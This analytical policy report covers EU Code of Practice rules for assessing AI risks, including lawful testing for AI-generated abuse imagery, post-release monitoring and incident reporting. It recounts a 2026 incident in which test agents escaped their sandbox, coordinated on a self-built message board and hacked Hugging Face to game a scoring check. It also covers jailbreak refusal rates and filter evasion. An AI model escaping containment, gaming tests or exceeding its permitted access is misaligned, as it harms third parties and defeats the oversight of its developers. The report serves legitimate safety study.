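No US federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but testers there are still subject to stricter federal laws. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, concluded that the US constitution protects some but not all AI-generated CSAM as free speech. This is little help to testers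 because they can't know beforehand which kind a model will produce.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, meaning immunity for testers who meet set conditions. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later government could withdraw the promise. Because abusers might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would keep out most impostors, but not an abuser who already works there. After the Grok case, she called for immediate hearings in Congress, according to *Riana Pfefferkorn* (Stanford HAI).

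### The British testing defence

The British government proposed a solution in November 2025. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law either prevented companies from testing for CSAM and NCII or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did, so developers could not check whether their safeguards worked. Parliament then included a legal defence for such testing in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

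The relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but the minister can authorise particular testers only after making regulations, which need Parliament's approval. The ordinary offences still apply to a company without an authorisation. The Act doesn't restrict authorisation to certain types of organisation, so the minister could choose AI companies, charities or government officials. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, charge testers for supervision, and make breaches punishable by a fine.

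Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, that would have required providers to assess how likely their services were to be used to make CSAM. Some providers would also have had to report any risk to the regulator Ofcom within two working days. The Act's section on CSAM generators does not contain this duty, and the testing defence, which can make a test lawful, does not require anyone to run one.

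In the EU, the new ban leaves legal defences for such tests to national law, so the same test could be lawful in one country and criminal in another. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, who work at institutions in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, used a harmless substitute in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) because generating CSAM is illegal in their jurisdictions.

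Even a few authorised tests could help providers that have no authorisation. If an authorised body tested several models both directly and with a harmless substitute, other providers would learn how well the substitute predicts the result of direct testing.

### Searching the training data

A developer can look for known CSAM in its training data without viewing any. Hotlines compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image they have confirmed as illegal, and developers compare these with the hashes of their own files. A match is strong evidence that the dataset contains a known abuse image, but a dataset with no matches may still contain images that hotlines have not hashed or that the method cannot recognise.

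In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory documented child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. He discussed the problem in the Stanford Law School podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. Attention has since widened to lawful images, because a model may combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended removing images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content.

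Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images, and the best method detected 94% of the children. At that rate, filtering a dataset with 100 million pictures of children would leave six million in it. A provider that says it has filtered its data therefore also needs to report how much its filter misses.

### Inferring the ability from harmless parts

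According to Mithani, Thorn suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult should count as capable of making sexual images of children. Where the law allows, testers can check each ability separately without ever asking for the combination. But this test would flag a great many image models without showing which are the most dangerous or whether their safeguards work.

Testing with harmless combinations of concepts provides better evidence. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM. They ran a detector on two datasets, removed the pictures of children it found, and trained image models from scratch on what remained. They then prompted the models for a child wearing glasses in many different wordings, and human raters judged the results.

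The filtered models needed only 9 to 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of producing the proxy at least once, which means more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. When software improved the wording automatically, 7 to 9 attempts were enough. Raters judged the children from filtered models to be about seven years older than those from unfiltered models, but their average age was still only about 15.

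Kale and colleagues ran a similar experiment with hair colour and glasses. A model whose training data included 750 pictures of people with glasses, none of them blonde, produced blonde people with glasses about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 such pictures, the rate was 1.5%. When the researchers used black hair instead and steered the model more deliberately, it produced the combination over 25% of the time with only 250 pictures. A test that imitates ordinary use can therefore give a low rate for a model that a determined user could easily exploit.

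A provider should treat a bad result on such a proxy as a warning, but a good result is harder to interpret because, as Creţu and colleagues acknowledge, CSAM is more complex than a child with glasses. Their images all contain faces and often show no body, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other. They can't confirm that the proxy is good, since that would require running the illegal test.

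### Testing refusals and filters

Many hosted systems check a request before generating anything. Testers can disconnect the image generator, send written requests and record which ones pass the check, so a failure produces a log entry instead of an image. This shows whether the system refuses those particular wordings, but not what the model would generate if an innocent-looking request got through.

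Kale and colleagues also warn that testers' requests may not resemble those of real offenders. They recommend that companies share information about attempted misuse through programmes run by trusted organisations. Even tests limited to text need legal advice and support for staff, because producing material such as sexual extortion messages raises legal and psychological problems. Testers should also include lawful requests, such as those for children's medical illustrations, because otherwise a system that refuses every request about children would get a perfect score.

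A second safeguard, the output filter, checks each generated image before the user sees it. A provider can give this filter to a hotline, which runs it on real CSAM and returns only the error rates. This is the most direct lawful evidence that most providers can get. If the filter missed 10 of 1,000 images, the true miss rate for similar material would be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, with 95% confidence. But the provider's own model might produce images unlike those in the hotline's collection, and the hotline can't generate any to test the filter on.

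The arrangement is also slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team has to wait for feedback from partners when its detection software performs badly. Kale and colleagues add that no public benchmark exists for comparing such filters, so different providers' error rates may not be meaningfully comparable.

### Testing for NCII with volunteers

Providers have more freedom with adults, because adults can agree to a test. A volunteer could supply photographs of herself and let testers ask the model to undress her. The prompt could falsely state that she has not consented, to test whether the model complies anyway, as Reuters found Grok did. Her consent agreement should cover how the images are stored, who may see the results, and her right to have them deleted at any time. Testers should choose volunteers who are clearly well over 18, in case the model makes someone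 look younger.

Such a test can measure how often the model complies for those people and requests. But a small group of volunteers can't represent everyone, and few celebrities are likely to take part, so the test may miss the model's ability to depict famous people by name. Testers can use synthetic faces in much larger numbers without exposing anyone, but a model may treat them differently from photographs of real people.

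Some legal risk remains. The British testing defence can cover the offence of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult, and *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) confirms that the government intended the defence to cover non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A tester without authorisation should have written proof of consent before starting.

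### Models that anyone can download

According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-made abuse material and most models that offenders have adapted to make it come from open models. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a webpage linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Testing the original model with its safeguards on reveals little about this danger, because users can remove the filters and train the model further.

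Creţu and colleagues therefore repeated their proxy test after training the filtered models further. The models then needed no more attempts than an unfiltered model on one dataset, and one more on the other. Filtering also made no detectable difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child.

The researchers then tested whether perfect filtering would help. They needed a concept absent from the training data, so they used a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. So even a model trained without images of children could probably learn to generate them.

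For a downloadable model, the useful measurement is how much time, money and skill it takes to undo the safeguards. Testers can measure this with a harmless concept that the developer has tried to block. The same test makes sense for a hosted model if the provider lets customers train their own versions. The test can't show whether someone will find a better way to modify the model after release.

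### What companies disclose

Kale and colleagues checked the public model and system cards of 14 widely used image and video generators for tests concerning children, explicit content and CSAM.

| Generator | What its public card reports |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Tests in all three areas |
| DALL-E 3 | Tests of explicit content only |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | No tests in any of the three areas |
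| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney | No card |

The audit records only whether a card reports a test, not how often the model failed. A company whose card reports no test may still have run one. Companies may keep quiet for fear of legal trouble, and Kale and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure could help offenders find weakly protected models. A provider could avoid helping offenders by publishing its methods and overall failure rates and giving the details only to the AI Office.

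The gap matters because several of these companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Mithani found it unclear what companies were actually doing. Anthropic told her that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Thorn has published progress reports, but it is not fully independent because it helped write the principles. The audit of model cards is closer to an independent check, although it also involved Thorn staff and covered only documents. It found CSAM tests in the card for OpenAI's Sora 2 but not in those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1.

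### Setting a limit in advance

Capability tiers work badly for these harms because small and old image models can already cause them, so a provider needs another criterion that the Code permits. Creţu and colleagues suggest one based on time. They add the time needed to modify the model to the time needed to generate and check images until an offender has a 95% chance of success. The total must exceed a threshold the developer chooses, such as 20 years.

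Suppose a hosted model takes ten seconds per attempt and users can't modify it. Twenty years of continuous attempts would total about 63 million, so no more than about one in 21 million may succeed. To show this by testing alone, a provider would need about 63 million proxy trials without a failure, by the rule of three. The filtered models in the experiment would have failed within about two minutes.

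Data filtering is therefore far too weak on its own, and the provider has to rely on several safeguards together. Closing accounts after a few blocked requests would limit the number of attempts, though offenders can open new accounts and share methods that work. The table shows a possible set of criteria.

| Evidence | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Hash search of the training data | No known CSAM remains; if any turns up after training, the provider retrains the model without it |
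| Proxy test of the whole hosted system | The upper end of the confidence interval is below a rate set beforehand |
| Hotline's test of the output filter | The filter reaches a minimum detection rate on real material |
| NCII test with volunteers | The system never undresses a person who, according to the request, has not agreed |
| Proxy test after modification, for downloadable models | Undoing the safeguards takes about as much effort as training a new model |

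Researchers disagree about how strict such limits should be. Kale and colleagues want strong guarantees because every such image is illegal and can harm a particular child. Creţu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee complete prevention, partly because people disagree about what some images show, so they would aim instead to make a model useless to offenders. That goal is easier to test, but it requires knowing what offenders would find useful, and a model that meets it could still occasionally make illegal images.

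The condition for downloadable models is the hardest to meet, because existing ways of modifying a model usually take less than an hour. It follows from the aim that Creţu and colleagues set for open models. A provider that adopted it today would probably have to keep most capable image models off download sites. The provider could object that offenders already have other models to modify, but it would then have to show that its own wouldn't let them make more realistic images, or video they can't make now.

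## Monitoring, incidents and repeated assessment

A hosted image model that meets every condition for release may fail one of them a month later, because the provider has added video or because users have found a wording that gets past the filters. Assessments of other risks go out of date in the same way, because the provider tests a particular version of the model, with certain tools and safeguards, and makes assumptions about who will use it and for what.

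The provider makes some of the changes, for instance by training the model further or letting it browse the web. Its customers make others when they connect the model to new systems, such as a company's payroll. Users can also get better performance from an unchanged model, for instance by giving it more computing time than its testers did.

### When the provider must reopen the assessment

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risk acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give several examples of such grounds. One is that a condition named in the Model Report has come true, since the report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for release would no longer hold. A provider that relies on its chatbot's refusals could name the publication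 of a method that defeats them in most attempts. If it names only "a major change in the threat", it can nearly always deny that the condition has been met.

The other examples are a change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, a change in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate. The incident may involve a similar model from another company, so a provider can be required to reassess its own model after a competitor's incident.

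The provider must finish the update within a "reasonable" time. If it deliberately changes the model, it must complete a full round of assessment before customers get the new version.

For its most capable models, the provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one for every risk. The exception for unchanged models leaves a gap, because a model whose users grew from one million to 100 million could do far more harm without changing. The provider would then have to send an update only if it recognised that this growth undermined the reasoning in its earlier report, which a provider that monitors little is unlikely to do.

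### Evidence from actual use

Measure 3.5 therefore requires "appropriate" monitoring after release. A provider that runs its own products on the model must monitor it there too. Samwald and colleagues list 11 methods as examples. The provider must consider them but does not have to use them all. The table covers the main ones.

| Source | What it can add | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often people attempt something, and in what words | Use of downloaded copies |
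| User feedback and incident forms | Harm that isn't visible in the conversation itself | Harm that victims don't notice or can't trace to the model |
| Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses | Ways around the safeguards | How many people already use them |
| Outside researchers with special access | Tests that the provider did not think of | Behaviour that appears only in ordinary use |
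| Searches of public forums, code sites and known malware | Methods that misusers share | Private groups |

The provider must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The researchers also get the model's chain of thought, where available, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. The provider may not train on their tests without permission. It may not hold back their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

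Usage logs can show how often a dangerous situation arises, which no test before release can. In the hospital example, the 2% share of criminal groups that attempt an attack in a given year was a guess. Records of accounts that the provider closed for planning such attacks would at least show whether the number is rising. Usage data can also reveal that a test was misleading. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison at OpenAI is one of the few published analyses of this kind with figures. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, so a risk estimate based on the test alone would have been too high.

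Misuse is hard to count because genuine attempts are rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and in 100 of them the user is planning a cyberattack. An automated filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags about 100,090 conversations a day, of which 90 are genuine. A provider that published the number of flags would overstate misuse about a thousandfold, and one that changed its filter could report a fall in misuse when there had been none. The provider needs people to check a random sample of flags to estimate how many are genuine. It also needs testers to send disguised requests, because the flags don't include the ten attempts the filter missed.

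Privacy limits how far this checking can go. The Code suggests privacy-preserving logs and analysis of metadata (details such as the time and length of a conversation). These can show that a kind of request has become more common, but may not show whether one person sent harmless-looking pieces of an attack from five accounts. Deleting conversations quickly protects users, but the provider then can't review them if police discover an attack months later. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about what led up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears of it. A provider could reduce this conflict by deleting most conversations early and keeping only those a reviewer has confirmed as serious misuse.

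The provider of an openly downloadable model has no logs from copies that people run on their own computers. It can still search forums and malware for traces of the model, and ask companies that build on the model for reports. But finding no misuse is much weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a hosted model.

At a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how usage analysis can support monitoring and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. CADE describes only what usage analysis can contribute, so the German site Digital Magazin probably goes too far in presenting it as a firm expectation under Measure 3.5. Still, a provider with millions of users would find it hard to argue that monitoring without any usage analysis was appropriate.

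### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code covers harm that has already occurred. The provider must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report them. If its model contributed to serious harm, even indirectly, or the provider has good reason to suspect that it did, the provider must send the AI Office an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

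| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

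The order makes more sense as a ranking of how fast the harm can spread than of how serious it is, because a death comes third and other power companies may still be able to protect themselves from an attack that is under way.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any advice to the authorities. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that and adds a root cause analysis, including which safeguards failed. The provider must keep the records for at least five years.

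All the deadlines start on the day the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet. For example, if a low-skilled group shut down a hospital with a chatbot's help, the provider might never find out, or might find out only when police searched a suspect's laptop.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that its products use to block hacking, so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according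 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

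OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. These outside researchers drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, but they had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the agents attacked a real company to pass a test, so a loss-of-control scenario need not start with a model trying to escape.

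The incident also shows a weakness in estimates that treat each run of a model as separate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. But within a few hours of one agent's first message, more than 50 others joined. Testers who ran the model one agent at a time could have measured its behaviour accurately and still missed that agents would join each other in this way.

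OpenAI had warnings from late May, when one of its teams saw an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board to move through the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July after an outage, and resumed the cyber tests two days later. It linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the main break-in had ended. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, it would have run until 25 July.

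### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI then created a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that an assessment of ChatGPT as customers use it could have missed nearly all of this danger.

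OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training. A training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded attempts to probe the systems around a task, and these attempts became more common during the run. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

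OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run on 27 June had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, so making a pause the default may matter more than the monitoring itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also paused some training and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks.

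OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch something new. The outside researchers did not check the claim, and Greenblatt (2026) notes that the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope of the investigation.

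### Assessing the risk of the test itself

The Code requires providers to draw out a model's full ability, and testers often do this by removing its safeguards. Testers need to know more about a more capable model, but it can also do more damage if it gets out. OpenAI said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Code calls for assessment throughout a model's life, including development, but none of its ten commitments specifically addresses the danger that a test creates.

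A provider should therefore assess the risks of a dangerous test before running it. It should ask what the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would be hurt, and what sign of trouble would end the run. It should name someone with the authority to end the run, and start with a few agents before launching thousands. It should also check that the tasks can be solved, or let the model give up without penalty. The biology trial with beginners used harmless materials as a similar precaution.

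There is good reason to switch off filters that make a model refuse during a test, because refusals lower its score. A monitor that only observes does not affect the score unless the model behaves differently because it knows about the monitor. OpenAI left both out of the ExploitGym runs, although only the filters would have interfered with what it wanted to measure.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had safety incidents in recent months, and that the Commission has asked both companies how many they had.

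### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The alert of 27 June fits this definition fairly well. After a near miss, a provider may have to update its Model Report and review its Framework. But it has no separate duty to report the near miss, so the AI Office may hear of it only if the provider decides that the near miss undermines the earlier assessment, or mentions it in a report on a later incident.

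In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries share reports of AI failures and near misses, as international aviation does, and suggested starting with a pilot programme, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, promised early warnings in a declaration that Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It isn't clear how anyone will enforce the promise.

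Descriptions of near misses are more useful than counts, because another provider can check whether the same thing could happen in its own tests. Counts would be a poor way to rank companies, since a provider that monitors every test will find more near misses than one that monitors none, and would look worse as a result.

### Checking old estimates against events

If a provider's risk estimates are accurate, harms should occur about as often as it predicted. Suppose a provider lists 20 independent harms and gives each a 5% chance of occurring within a year. About one should occur. If four did, the estimates would look far too low, because accurate estimates would give only about a 1.6% chance of four or more.

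This check has little power for rare disasters. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the yearly risk were 1%, and about 35% if it were 10%, so a decade without one would do little to show whether the risk is tolerable. It makes more sense to check the smaller predictions that the risk estimate depends on, such as how many groups will attempt an attack or how often a safeguard will fail.

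The Code requires a provider's Framework to estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, a prediction that somebody can check within a few years. The safety margin must also account for uncertainties in the assessment, and Samwald and colleagues give the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. But a provider has to publish only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. The Code does not require it to publish its incident reports.

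The public record therefore allows only rough comparisons between risk estimates and incidents. X had rated the spread of CSAM as low risk before the Grok episode, but it gave no probability or time period, so it could always reply that the episode was unlikely but still possible. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators described her surprise at the attack. A probability that she or OpenAI had written down in June would have been more useful. The AI Office is better placed than outsiders to compare estimates with incidents because it receives both the signatories' estimates and their incident reports.

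## Deciding whether to proceed

Once a provider has estimated its model's systemic risks, it has to decide whether they are acceptable under the criteria in its Framework. Commitment 4 of the Code allows it to develop, release or use the model only if it decides they are. The provider sets those criteria itself, but it has to justify them to the AI Office and act on them, even if that delays a launch.

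### Tiers and safety margins

For each specified risk, the provider divides models into tiers. In Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and at least one to exceed the model's current capabilities. The provider must therefore describe a more dangerous model than its own and outline the safeguards such a model would need.

It must also leave a safety margin below each limit. Suppose a provider adopts the cyber tier from METR's example framework, which a model reaches when it completes eight-hour tasks half the time. The provider's best estimate for its model is four hours, with a confidence interval that runs up to six. If better tools could lengthen the tasks the model completes by a third after release, that upper figure could rise to eight hours. The provider should therefore already treat the model as having reached the tier, even though the best estimate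 is only half the limit.

The Code requires the margin to account for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. It doesn't specify how wide the margin should be. The Model Report must give details of the margin, so the AI Office can at least check the reasoning.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before proceeding. The provider must add safeguards, reassess the model and, as necessary, withhold it, restrict access to it or recall it. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a provider can't keep a dangerous model for its own staff to use.

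### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs further safeguards, while a risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries that use two limits like these usually require operators to reduce any risk between them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

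A provider could set a similar limit for attacks on hospitals, such as no more than 0.1 additional successful attacks a year from its model. In the earlier example with invented figures, the model added about 0.06 attacks a year on the central estimate if safeguards kept 80% of the groups from getting help. At the high end of the range, it added about 0.35. Whether the model passes would therefore depend on which estimate the provider used.

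This uncertainty is the main reason to prefer capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies can evaluate capabilities much more reliably than risks, because there is little data on past incidents and companies lack governments' intelligence about attackers. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Setting a risk threshold also requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, and most companies would probably prefer not to put that decision in writing.

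But a capability threshold can be measurable and still be in the wrong place. A company might unknowingly set a cyber threshold that implies far greater risk than its biology threshold. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

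The paper therefore recommends combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level, and set its capability threshold there. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capability threshold. For now, the risk estimate would inform these decisions but not settle them. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or run more thorough tests.

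This seems the best use of uncertain estimates, but it works only if the company publishes the acceptable risk it started from. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, provides only part of this information. It counts as systemic a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold gives a severity but no probability, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a one in 100 chance of such an incident or only one in a million.

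### From a test result to a release

OpenAI starts with automated tests, having set in advance the scores that may indicate a new tier. If a model reaches those scores, the company considers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and more expensive tests by outside organisations. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached the tier.

A model's tier determines which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and partly overlapping policy, has two main tiers. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI then judges the risk that remains with those safeguards in place and does not release the model if that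 risk is too high.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A series of thresholds lets a company strengthen its safeguards in steps, but the choice of safeguards then depends heavily on whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

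METR's example shows how specifically a framework can link tiers to safeguards. Before developing a model that can complete the eight-hour cyber tasks, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before release, it must verify the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking abilities. An outsider could check both conditions. OpenAI's second cyber tier, by contrast, refers to "substantial" help for small organisations and "reasonably hardened" targets, and the framework does not include the test scores that correspond to these words.

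OpenAI's framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which a provider can hardly observe in a laboratory, but the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks, including manipulation. The full Framework, which the AI Office receives, may contain more than the public summary.

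### Ruling out a tier

OpenAI uses some tests only to rule a tier out. If a model can't exploit software flaws that somebody has already described, it almost certainly can't find and exploit unknown ones, so a low score can rule the tier out, provided that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A model that can exploit known flaws may still fail with unknown ones, so the company needs better evidence after a high score.

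A company then has to decide what to do while it is unsure. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. The product therefore needed the safeguards for High models before release, although nobody had shown that it could help a beginner make a weapon.

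This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, where it belongs when a mistake could kill many people. But it disadvantages users with legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI restricted a later model, the company warned that the safeguards might wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

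### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

That later model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

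At this point OpenAI had only preliminary test results and experts' opinions, but it acted on them. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, meaning that a model does what its developers intend. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

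On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the training data had included information about those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

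Experts then tried Astra on well-protected software. It built an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

### When tests run out

Like the AI Security Institute's longest cyber tasks, ExploitBench had become too easy to show the limits of the best model, so OpenAI had to replace the score with demonstrations and judgement. The demonstrations are strong evidence that Astra can do what the experts saw it do. They don't quite establish that it meets the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, because OpenAI does not say how many.

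The judgement deserves some trust here because it went against OpenAI's commercial interest. The Critical rating delayed the product and restricted its use. If OpenAI had used similar judgement to place Astra below the threshold, outsiders would have had much more reason to ask for the details. It makes sense for a Framework to let judgement raise a model's tier, but to let it lower the tier only with evidence that an outside expert has reviewed.

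The Critical rating also creates a problem under the Code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so Astra appears to have reached it. OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier for something worse than a model that can break into many well-protected systems by itself, and develop a test that could detect it.

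### Testing the safeguards

After the Critical rating, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the dangerous ability, so it had to justify release by pointing to its safeguards. Appendix 3.3 of the Code calls for especially thorough tests when so much depends on safeguards. These must cover whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people can get around them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

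The first obstacle for attackers is the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10).

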